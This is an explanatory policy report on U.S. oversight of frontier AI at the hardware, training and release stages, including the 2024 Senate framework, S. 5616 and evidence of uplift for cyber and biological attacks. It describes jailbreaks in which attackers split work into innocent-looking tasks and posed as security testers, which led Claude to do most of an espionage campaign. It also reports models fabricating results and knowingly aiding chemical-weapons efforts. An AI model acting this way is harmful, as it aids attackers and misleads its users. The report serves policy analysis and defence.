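# Federal oversight of frontier AI chips, training and release to prevent extreme misuse

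## What is federal oversight of frontier AI?

Federal oversight of frontier AI is the U.S. government's supervision of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It can take the form of reporting duties, government tests before a model goes on sale, licenses, or export controls, which require a government license to provide an item or technology to foreign places or persons. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model in the United States. The government relies instead on voluntary testing and on older export powers, which the Commerce Department extended to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

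In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed a more systematic plan for oversight at three stages: hardware, model development and deployment. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a statement from Reed's office, describes the plan as the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks, by which the senators meant mass harm through biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack.

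### From chips to a released model

Building a frontier model starts with a very large purchase of computer chips. Developers install specialized processors in data centers, link them so that they can share one calculation, and run a training program over huge collections of text, code, images and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, explains this process. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. When the model makes a mistake in training, the program adjusts the weights. After training, anyone who has the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model.

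The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. American proposals repeatedly use a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden made it a provisional trigger for reporting in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order also set a trigger for data centers, a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At that peak rate, a data center would take a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the peak rate, and at a third of it the same run would take about five weeks.

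These facts explain why governments take an interest in the early steps. Chips are physical goods that cross borders, and an agency can ask who bought them and where they went. A training run of this size takes weeks, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organizations attempt such a run, and those that do plan it in advance. The weights are a third concern, because a thief who copies them avoids the time and expense of training.

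Training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, however, and it has become less accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements have increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training and from more computing power when the model is used. A threshold based on the number of training operations may miss some of these improvements.

Developers release models in one of two ways. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, through an app or through an interface that lets other software send requests. It can then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters, check accounts and monitor use. These safeguards do fail, because users find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Sometimes users simply rephrase a request or break it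 into smaller steps. But a developer that hosts its own model can fix the fault, close an account or shut the model down.

Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download. Such an open-weight model is valuable to researchers and small firms that cannot afford to train their own. But the developer cannot recall it, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is watching. A government that discovers a danger in a hosted model can still act after release, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. With an open-weight model, it has to act before release or accept that copies will stay in circulation.

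### The three stages in the senators' framework

The senators attached duties to each of these steps. At the hardware stage, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report big purchases to an oversight body, according to AGORA's copy of the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). They would also have to know and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. These requirements are called know-your-customer rules, after similar rules that banks have long followed.

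At the development stage, a company would notify the oversight body before starting to train a frontier model. The company would also build in safeguards against the four risks and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent leaks or theft of the model.

The framework becomes demanding at deployment, since a developer would have to undergo an evaluation and obtain a license before releasing a model. Licenses would come in tiers. A developer could release a low-risk model as open source, but might be allowed to release a riskier one only to vetted customers or to the public in a limited form. Evaluators could consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. They could not refuse a license because of bias, misinformation or harm to jobs.

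The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the bill that followed the framework, uses "deployment" broadly. The term covers any act by which a developer releases, sells or gives access to a model outside its own custody, including both hosted and open-weight models.

The framework was a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group and never had legal force, although AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, labels it "enacted". It was written for models that did not yet exist. It would cover a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the model was either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

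Other documents use different criteria for which models are covered, which causes much confusion. Order 14110 required reporting for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. The order would therefore have covered a biology model trained with 10^24 operations, but the framework would not. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, has no compute threshold. Officials use classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". A modestly sized model that is good at breaking into computers could therefore qualify when an enormous model without that ability could not.

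### The dangers and the people

The four risks work in two different ways. With biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the fear is that a model will supply knowledge that an attacker lacks. Executive Order 14110 describes this as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". The attacker still has to obtain and handle materials, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it remains difficult to assess how much those material barriers hold people back. With cyber attacks, the model can do much of the work itself by finding flaws in software and writing the code to exploit them, and the attacker doesn't need a laboratory.

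In both cases the important measure is uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do without it. For example, a model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who already has the textbook.

The senators' later bill added radiological threats to the 2024 list of four, as the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan announced in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Neither the framework nor the bill covers another danger named in Order 14110, that a model might evade human control by deception. Both deal with people misusing a model, which is a separate problem from a model misbehaving on its own.

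The senators spoke of misuse by foreign adversaries, terrorists and "less sophisticated bad actors". State services come first in the government's recent statements. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had acted against Anthropic's models because he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy them. In Order 14409, President Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting criminals who use AI to break into computers.

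A single measure is unlikely to work equally well against states, terrorists and criminals. A state intelligence service employs its own scientists and may be able to steal weights or train a model domestically, so a chatbot's refusal will not delay it for long. A terrorist cell is more likely to lack trained people, so a refusal could matter a great deal. The threat from criminals is the least hypothetical of the three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

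### The agencies

No single agency is in charge of all this. Five do most of the work or would be likely to:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, administers export controls on goods, software and technology, and can tell an individual company that it needs a license.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests models for dangerous capabilities under voluntary agreements with their developers.
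- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, helps to run the classified cyber tests under Order 14409, and its director decides which models the order covers.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, directs the defense of civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and utilities.
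- The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with nuclear secrets; Order 14110 gave it the task of building tools to test models for nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025. Lutnick announced the change saying "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," but FedScoop judged at the time that the center's main role had stayed more or less the same. The center had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 NIST, its parent standards institute, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for pre-deployment evaluations.

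On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST's site now calls the center the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its work includes unclassified evaluations of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. Its place in the government may also be changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, after what a White House official described as coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

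### From October 2023 to November 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. The senators published their framework on April 16, 2024, and introduced it as a bill on December 19, with Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, as a fifth sponsor. The bill would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department, but it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

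On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Order 14110 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). For more than a year afterward, federal policy favored lighter rules and voluntary cooperation.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and it expressly does not authorize any mandatory license. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which imposes an export license requirement on one company immediately, without public rulemaking. The letter required a license before any foreign person anywhere could use the company's Mythos and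 Fable models, as Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. By the next day it had shut off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos.

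The administration returned to cooperation in September, when Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The Congress elected in the midterms of November 3, 2026 convenes in January 2027, and any AI bill that the present Congress has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

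### The dispute

The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a long-standing tension in American policy between supporting innovation and reducing risks to safety and security. Poor evidence makes this tension harder to resolve, because rules written too early may be useless or harmful, but the harm they are meant to prevent may happen before the evidence is conclusive.

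Supporters of mandatory controls before release argue that a sufficiently capable model could help a few people do harm on a vast scale, that nobody can recall published weights, and that a voluntary scheme fails as soon as one important developer declines to join. Opponents argue that waiting for official permission would slow American companies while foreign rivals carried on, and that the government will do better by working with developers than by regulating them. The vice president voiced this preference for cooperation over regulation at the launch of the September accord, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

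## How much do advanced models help attackers?

The senators' framework depends on the factual claim that a sufficiently capable model lets people cause mass harm they could not otherwise cause. Testing that claim requires measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with the model than without it. Proof that a hacker used a chatbot doesn't establish uplift, because the hacker might have succeeded without it. A model's high score on a virology test is also insufficient, because correct answers may not help anyone in a laboratory.

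The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is uneven. There are many published cases of real misuse in cyber attacks, but they have no comparison group. On biology, researchers have run controlled trials, but the public record of misuse is a handful of ambiguous cases. On chemical and nuclear weapons, there is very little evidence from either trials or real misuse.

### Cyber attacks

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the company's Claude models to break into organizations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

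The operators built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The software broke an attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked harmless alone, and gave them to several copies of the model. The operators told Claude they were testing defenses for legitimate security firms. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimated at 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

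Claude also hindered the group. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. Most of the tools were ordinary, freely available security software. A state service could presumably have run the same campaign with more staff, so the model mainly saved it labor. Anthropic estimated how much from the speed and volume of the requests.

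Other kinds of attackers have since adopted the same method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. The group used AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. When security software recognized one of the group's programs, the agents rewrote it until it escaped detection. A Chinese-speaking team, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organizations and had Claude search security products for unknown flaws around the clock.

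The criminals in these cases wanted money. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, took more than a terabyte from one technology company. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A lone French-speaking activist also attacked European political parties, think tanks and news outlets, and copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

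Anthropic's investigators believe that even a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled operators. They are well placed to judge, but they picked these cases because they were notable, and outsiders cannot check most of the details. The company also sees only activity on its own service, so it has no record of what attackers do with open-weight models on their own machines.

The attackers in the cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used the more capable Fable or Mythos. Anthropic credits the stronger models' safeguards, which is plausible, but the general public also had no access to Mythos. A rule limited to Mythos-class models would not have covered any of these attacks.

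A larger study gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the next six.

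Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. Malware was the most common request, made by 560 of the 832. Only 54 used Claude to move between machines inside a network they had already entered, but this was the technique most strongly associated with a high score. A user's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), as one would expect if the model were making up for users' lack of skill.

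The trend deserves some caution. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and Claude itself graded the users' skill. The researchers also accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score measures how dangerous the help looked, so an account can score highly without a successful break-in.

The newest models are better at hacking than the ones in these cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, describes their cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company had released up to that September. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests Anthropic reported, including one based on the Firefox browser. These are Anthropic's measurements of its own models. Officials run separate tests under Order 14409 but keep them classified,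 so outsiders cannot compare the two sets of results.

The premise is fairly well supported for cyber attacks. Models save attackers a great deal of labor, and small teams now run campaigns that used to take larger ones. But the published cases are espionage, theft and extortion. None caused harm on the scale the senators had in mind, and none documents the step from stealing a company's data to an attack such as disabling a power grid.

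### Biology on paper

There are better experiments in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them hard problems to solve at a computer. Some worked with several leading models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The problems came from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

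Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests also had scores from experts who could use the internet but no AI, and the novices with models beat them on three. In many cases the models scored higher working alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models' full capability. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

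The study has some weaknesses. Just ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with models and without, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Still, the effect is large and fits what others have found. A researcher at METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anthropic reported that Claude went from below expert level on a virology troubleshooting test to comfortably above it within a year.

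### Biology at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices who use models do much better in the laboratory, as they do on tests. In the largest public trial of its kind, they randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

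The participants worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructors or written procedures. Three of their five tasks together represented the core skills needed to produce a virus. Of the 77 participants with access to AI models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6 percent) who had only the internet.

The models may still have made a difference. The number of people who succeeded differed by only one between the groups, and too few succeeded for the trial to reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

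Other results suggest a modest benefit. Among people with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without, though this difference just missed statistical significance. People with models also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis, which the researchers added after the fact, suggests models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean models lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

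Experts and forecasters had expected a bigger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. From this companion survey, Hong and colleagues cite forecasts of 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the group with models. Both were far too high. Experts seem to underestimate how hard this work is for a beginner, with or without AI.

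A smaller trial pointed the other way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favor about one time in four. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the trial provides little evidence of what a person could do alone.

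The test scores and the laboratory results differ so much partly because different people ask the questions. Specialists write the test questions in precise technical language, while a beginner doesn't know what to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong. In the larger trial, models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analyzing genetic sequences and recommending materials, and people with models requested the right materials no more often than people without them.

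The rest is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing or watching. Keeping a sample free of contamination and recognizing unhealthy cells are both hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In an earlier version of the exercise at Los Alamos, a model with voice and vision capabilities repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

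### People who already have training

A terrorist group might recruit a biologist, and a state program employs hundreds. How much a model helps trained people may therefore matter more than how much it helps beginners. However, all the public trials with trained people have involved only written work.

In one trial, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defense, 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Procedures written with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, contained 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with the earlier Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete procedure, and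 the best still had two critical errors. In a second trial, ten biologists tried to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and graders found technical gaps in even the best plans.

The same company had more than a dozen experts test the model directly. The typical expert thought it saved meaningful time, but none thought it matched a world-leading specialist. It summarized published research very well but was poor at telling a workable idea from a bad one. Several experts found it most helpful in the fields they knew least, although one warned that people are also worst at spotting errors in those fields.

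By September 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The first judgment and the laboratory trial don't quite conflict, because they rest on different models and different evidence. Hong and colleagues tested older models and measured what beginners achieved. Anthropic relied on expert opinion, planning exercises and automated tests, and deliberately erred on the side of caution. No published trial has measured what beginners can do in a laboratory with models of the Mythos class.

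Outside reviewers at MCNAIR have pressed the company on its second judgment, calling for new tests developed with third parties, larger trials with human participants and independent risk assessments. They seem right, because a government deciding whether to license a model would currently be relying on trials with a few dozen volunteers and on the developer's own reading of the results.

Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse adds a little evidence from real cases. It describes five cases of biological research that could serve medicine or weapons. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. One scientist spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with two of the company's weakest models, because filters blocked that kind of work on the stronger ones. Anthropic rated the models' help as mostly clerical. In another case, a much stronger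 model, Opus 5, drafted a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour.

These scientists already had laboratories, colleagues and state support, so the models sped up their work rather than giving them a capability they lacked. The cases do show that researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service want American models badly enough to get around the company's controls.

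### Chemical and nuclear weapons

The senators list chemical and nuclear weapons alongside biological ones, but there is much less public evidence on how much models help with them. None of the trials described above tested chemical or nuclear work. Anthropic's human testing of Mythos Preview for chemical risks consisted of sessions with two experts in chemical weapons synthesis, whose impressions matched those of the biologists. A test with two people can reveal an obvious danger but is too small to measure uplift.

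Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some tests where Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer, the models knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons in small ways. This shows that their safeguards were imperfect, but not that the help would have been useful to a chemist.

There is good reason to expect less uplift for nuclear weapons. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that governments can limit these weapons by controlling fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Even if a model explained bomb design perfectly, an attacker would still need that material. Biological agents, by contrast, occur in nature and reproduce. The trials and cases discussed here do not cover radiological weapons.

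The closest thing to real evidence on weapons engineering involves conventional arms, which the framework does not cover. Anthropic says a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Its members split the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. Safeguards blocked many of their requests, but some got through. The group fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong. The group used Claude in place of software engineers, but it already had hardware and expertise of its own.

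### The skeptics' case

Skeptics hold that information was never the main obstacle. They argue that an attacker needs materials, hands-on skill, money, time and above all the wish to kill large numbers of people, and that a chatbot supplies none of these. The laboratory trials give this view real support, as does *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review that concludes that limited hands-on skill remains a significant barrier for non-experts and that the laboratory evidence on uplift is mixed.

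The trials were also easier than a real attack in some ways. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and did not require participants to acquire materials. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory, buy supplies without attracting attention, put all the steps together and find a way to spread the result. As for intent, none of the five biology cases that Anthropic published involved a terrorist or a beginner.

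One of several replies is that the evidence ages quickly. The 2025 trial used models that their makers have since replaced several times, and most of its participants had little practice in getting good work out of them.

AI can supply some kinds of skill as well as information. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a case study in which a person with no expertise in biology used Claude Code to retrain Evo 2, a specialized model of genetic data, and largely undid a safety measure its developers had built in. This kind of work happens entirely on a computer, so it requires no manual laboratory skill. But it does not produce a pathogen, and someone would still have to turn the retrained model's output into a living organism.

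Supporters of regulation give the most weight to an argument about scale. Suppose one would-be attacker in a thousand would succeed without help. An uplift of 1.4 would raise that to 1.4 in a thousand, and an uplift of 2.6 to 2.6 in a thousand. Both numbers are small, but if one success could kill millions of people, the added risk may be worth considerable effort to avoid. That conclusion depends on how many people would try and what they could achieve, and no laboratory trial can measure either. Ratios are also meaningless for people who would have no chance alone. The important question for them is whether a model creates a chance, and a trial of 153 people cannot detect a chance of one in ten thousand.

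The skeptics are right about beginners so far, at least in biology. Their case is weaker for trained people, who already have the hands-on skills, and it hardly applies to hacking, as the espionage campaigns show.

### Which stage could stop which attacker?

How attackers get hold of a model determines which of the senators' three stages could stop them. The state-linked users in Anthropic's cases mostly reached American models through resellers, false identities and servers in the United States, rather than stealing or building models. When Anthropic banned one reseller platform that served virologists, its operator was back within days. The platform also sent a competitor's model sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Chip controls do not prevent this kind of access. A state can also train its own model, which requires chips, or try to steal the weights of an American one, which security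 rules at the development stage are meant to prevent.

None of the criminals in the same cases needed to buy chips in bulk. They often used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Stolen keys give criminals computing power at the victim's expense and make their activity look like the victim's. The lone activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, without success.

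The controls that matter for criminals and lone attackers are therefore those on the released model, and these are uneven. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but its safeguards were less effective when the user split the work into innocent-looking pieces. These controls do not apply to open-weight models, which an attacker can run on a modest amount of rented computing power, too little to trigger the framework's reporting duties.

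The table applies this reasoning to the three kinds of attacker. Its entries are judgments about what each stage could do if it worked as the senators intended.

| Actor | Likely ways to get a capable model | Hardware stage | Development stage | Deployment stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State service | Resellers and false identities; stolen weights; a model trained at home | Could slow the training of a domestic model, but not the use of American models through accounts | Could prevent the theft of weights | Could raise the cost of access and force the use of weaker models; unlikely to stop a determined service |
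| Criminal group | Stolen API keys; resellers; open-weight models | Very little, because the group buys few chips | Could keep unreleased models out of reach | Could stop or expose many operations through refusals, account checks and monitoring, unless the group switches to an open-weight model |
| Lone attacker | An ordinary subscription; a stolen API key; an open-weight model | Almost nothing | Could help indirectly, if the developer builds in safeguards | The best chance of stopping the attacker, provided that the weights of comparable models are not public |

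## How would a law covering chips, training and release work?

The senators who proposed oversight at three stages in April 2024 turned their plan into a bill, S. 5616, that December. Congress took the bill no further than its introduction, the only action listed on the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024). The plan and the bill are still useful because they turn the idea into specific legal duties, and because a new law could easily repeat the bill's gaps.

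### From the framework to the bill

The framework takes up the last two pages of a letter published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024). The senators relied on hearing testimony, agency warnings and a few early experiments. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory had told a Senate committee that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. Another source was a researcher who had tricked a chatbot into explaining how to build a dirty bomb. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of this information online, but they worried about a single tool that would gather it for people without expertise.

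The senators called the letter an attempt to "start a dialogue" and invited comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that it wanted the plan to cover loss of control over AI systems as well as misuse. Eight months later, the senators had kept the focus on misuse but dropped the framework's two most demanding requirements, notice before training and a license before release.

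| | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Sellers and cloud companies vet customers and report large purchases or use | Sellers and cloud companies check foreign customers and report risky ones; owners of very large data centers report them |
| Before training | Developer notifies the oversight body | No notice |
| During training | Safeguards against four risks; cybersecurity standards | Red-teaming standards for five risks; cybersecurity standards |
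| Before release | Developer undergoes an evaluation and obtains a license | Developer runs a test that the government designed and gives written notice; an official may then review the model |
| Possible results | A license for open-source release, limited public use or vetted customers only | Release or prohibition |
| Body in charge | Four options | A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department |

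The framework would require an official's approval before a developer could release a model, while the bill would allow the release unless an official prohibited it. This difference matters most when the office is slow or short of staff, because a delay would block the release under the framework but allow it under the bill.

### Which models and data centers the bill covers

Suppose Alder, an invented American company, wants to train a general-purpose model and sell access to it. The U.S. Senate's text of the bill keeps the framework's threshold of 10^26 operations and covers the same two kinds of models, general-purpose ones and those built for the dangerous fields. It adds the condition that a covered model be accessible to users in the United States.

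The new condition is badly drafted. Nobody outside Alder can use the model until Alder releases it, so read literally, the condition would leave the training duties with no model to apply to. The drafters clearly meant those duties to apply during training, because they defined a developer to include someone who takes steps to start a training run. A court would probably follow that intention, but a reluctant company could use the wording to contest the duties.

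The same definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, that is, trains the finished model further for a particular purpose. A university laboratory that fine-tuned a covered open-weight model might therefore have the same testing and security duties as the company that built it. That fits poorly with the bill's statement that new requirements should not bar new entrants.

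The Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models can do, but the compute threshold would stay at 10^26 until Congress passed another law to change it. People also disagree about whether training compute is a good measure of danger.

A rough calculation shows how large Alder's project would have to be. A chip of the H100 type, which Nvidia makes, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. No developer gets that much out of it, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Meta's engineers used 38 to 43 percent of peak speed on up to 16,000 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At 40 percent, one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so:

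10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips

Faster chips do not necessarily reduce this number much. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the newer B300's peak as 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second but reports that the main stage of training used only 21 percent of it. At that rate Alder would need about 27,000 chips, compared with about 14,000 at 40 percent.

The bill also requires owners of very large data centers to report their names and the centers' locations. The threshold is a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. Alder's 32,000 chips would reach only a third of that, so the company could train a covered model in 90 days in a building that nobody has to report.

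Even this depends on how the government measures a chip's speed. The bill refers to a "theoretical maximum" but names no precision, and NVIDIA lists several peak speeds for the H100. At 16-bit precision, the listed speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second if the chip skips zeros, and half that if it doesn't. At 8-bit precision, also skipping zeros, it is 3,958 trillion. By the highest figure, about 25,000 H100s reach the threshold, and Alder's data center exceeds it by more than a quarter. Regulations would have to specify which speed to use, since the choice could change the number of chips needed to reach the threshold by a factor of four.

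The bill counts only machines that are physically together, so a company could also stay below the reporting threshold by dividing 120,000 chips equally between two distant sites.

Three months before the senators' bill, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule with the same two thresholds. Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Unlike the senators' bill, that proposal would have given the government advance notice of Alder's training run.

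### Buying the chips

Alder buys most of its chips and rents some computing power from a cloud company. The bill doesn't require either supplier to vet Alder, because its know-your-customer standards apply only to dealings with foreign persons.

The supplier would have to collect more information from a foreign buyer: its name, its internet address where relevant, where it would use the product, and who ultimately owns or controls it (its beneficial ownership). The supplier would also have to keep these records and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security.

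The definition of a foreign person leaves a loophole. Any company organized under American law and anyone in the country count as United States persons, so a foreign intelligence service could set up a company in Delaware and buy through it. A beneficial ownership check is a good way to expose such a company, but the bill requires one only for openly foreign customers.

The bill also covers smaller transactions than the framework, which applied only to sales and rentals of large amounts of computing power. The bill sets no minimum, and its definition of a cloud provider includes any company that sells basic processing, storage or networking over the internet. Unless the regulations set a minimum, a foreign shop that rents a small server for its website would go through the same checks as a foreign laboratory that rents 10,000 chips.

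### Training the model

Alder could start training without telling the government. It would have to report that it was following the bill's standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could use a general power over timelines to require an early report. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to do so, so the new office might not learn of the model until Alder was ready to sell it.

For some dangers that would be soon enough, because a terrorist cannot use a hosted model before its developer releases it. But a spy can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and an office that does not know about a training run cannot check how well the company is guarding them.

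During training, Alder would have to follow two sets of standards. One would cover red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm, and other ways to reduce the five risks. These standards could also cover the choice of training data. For example, an official might require developers to leave out certain research on dangerous viruses. The standards could not address harms outside the five risks.

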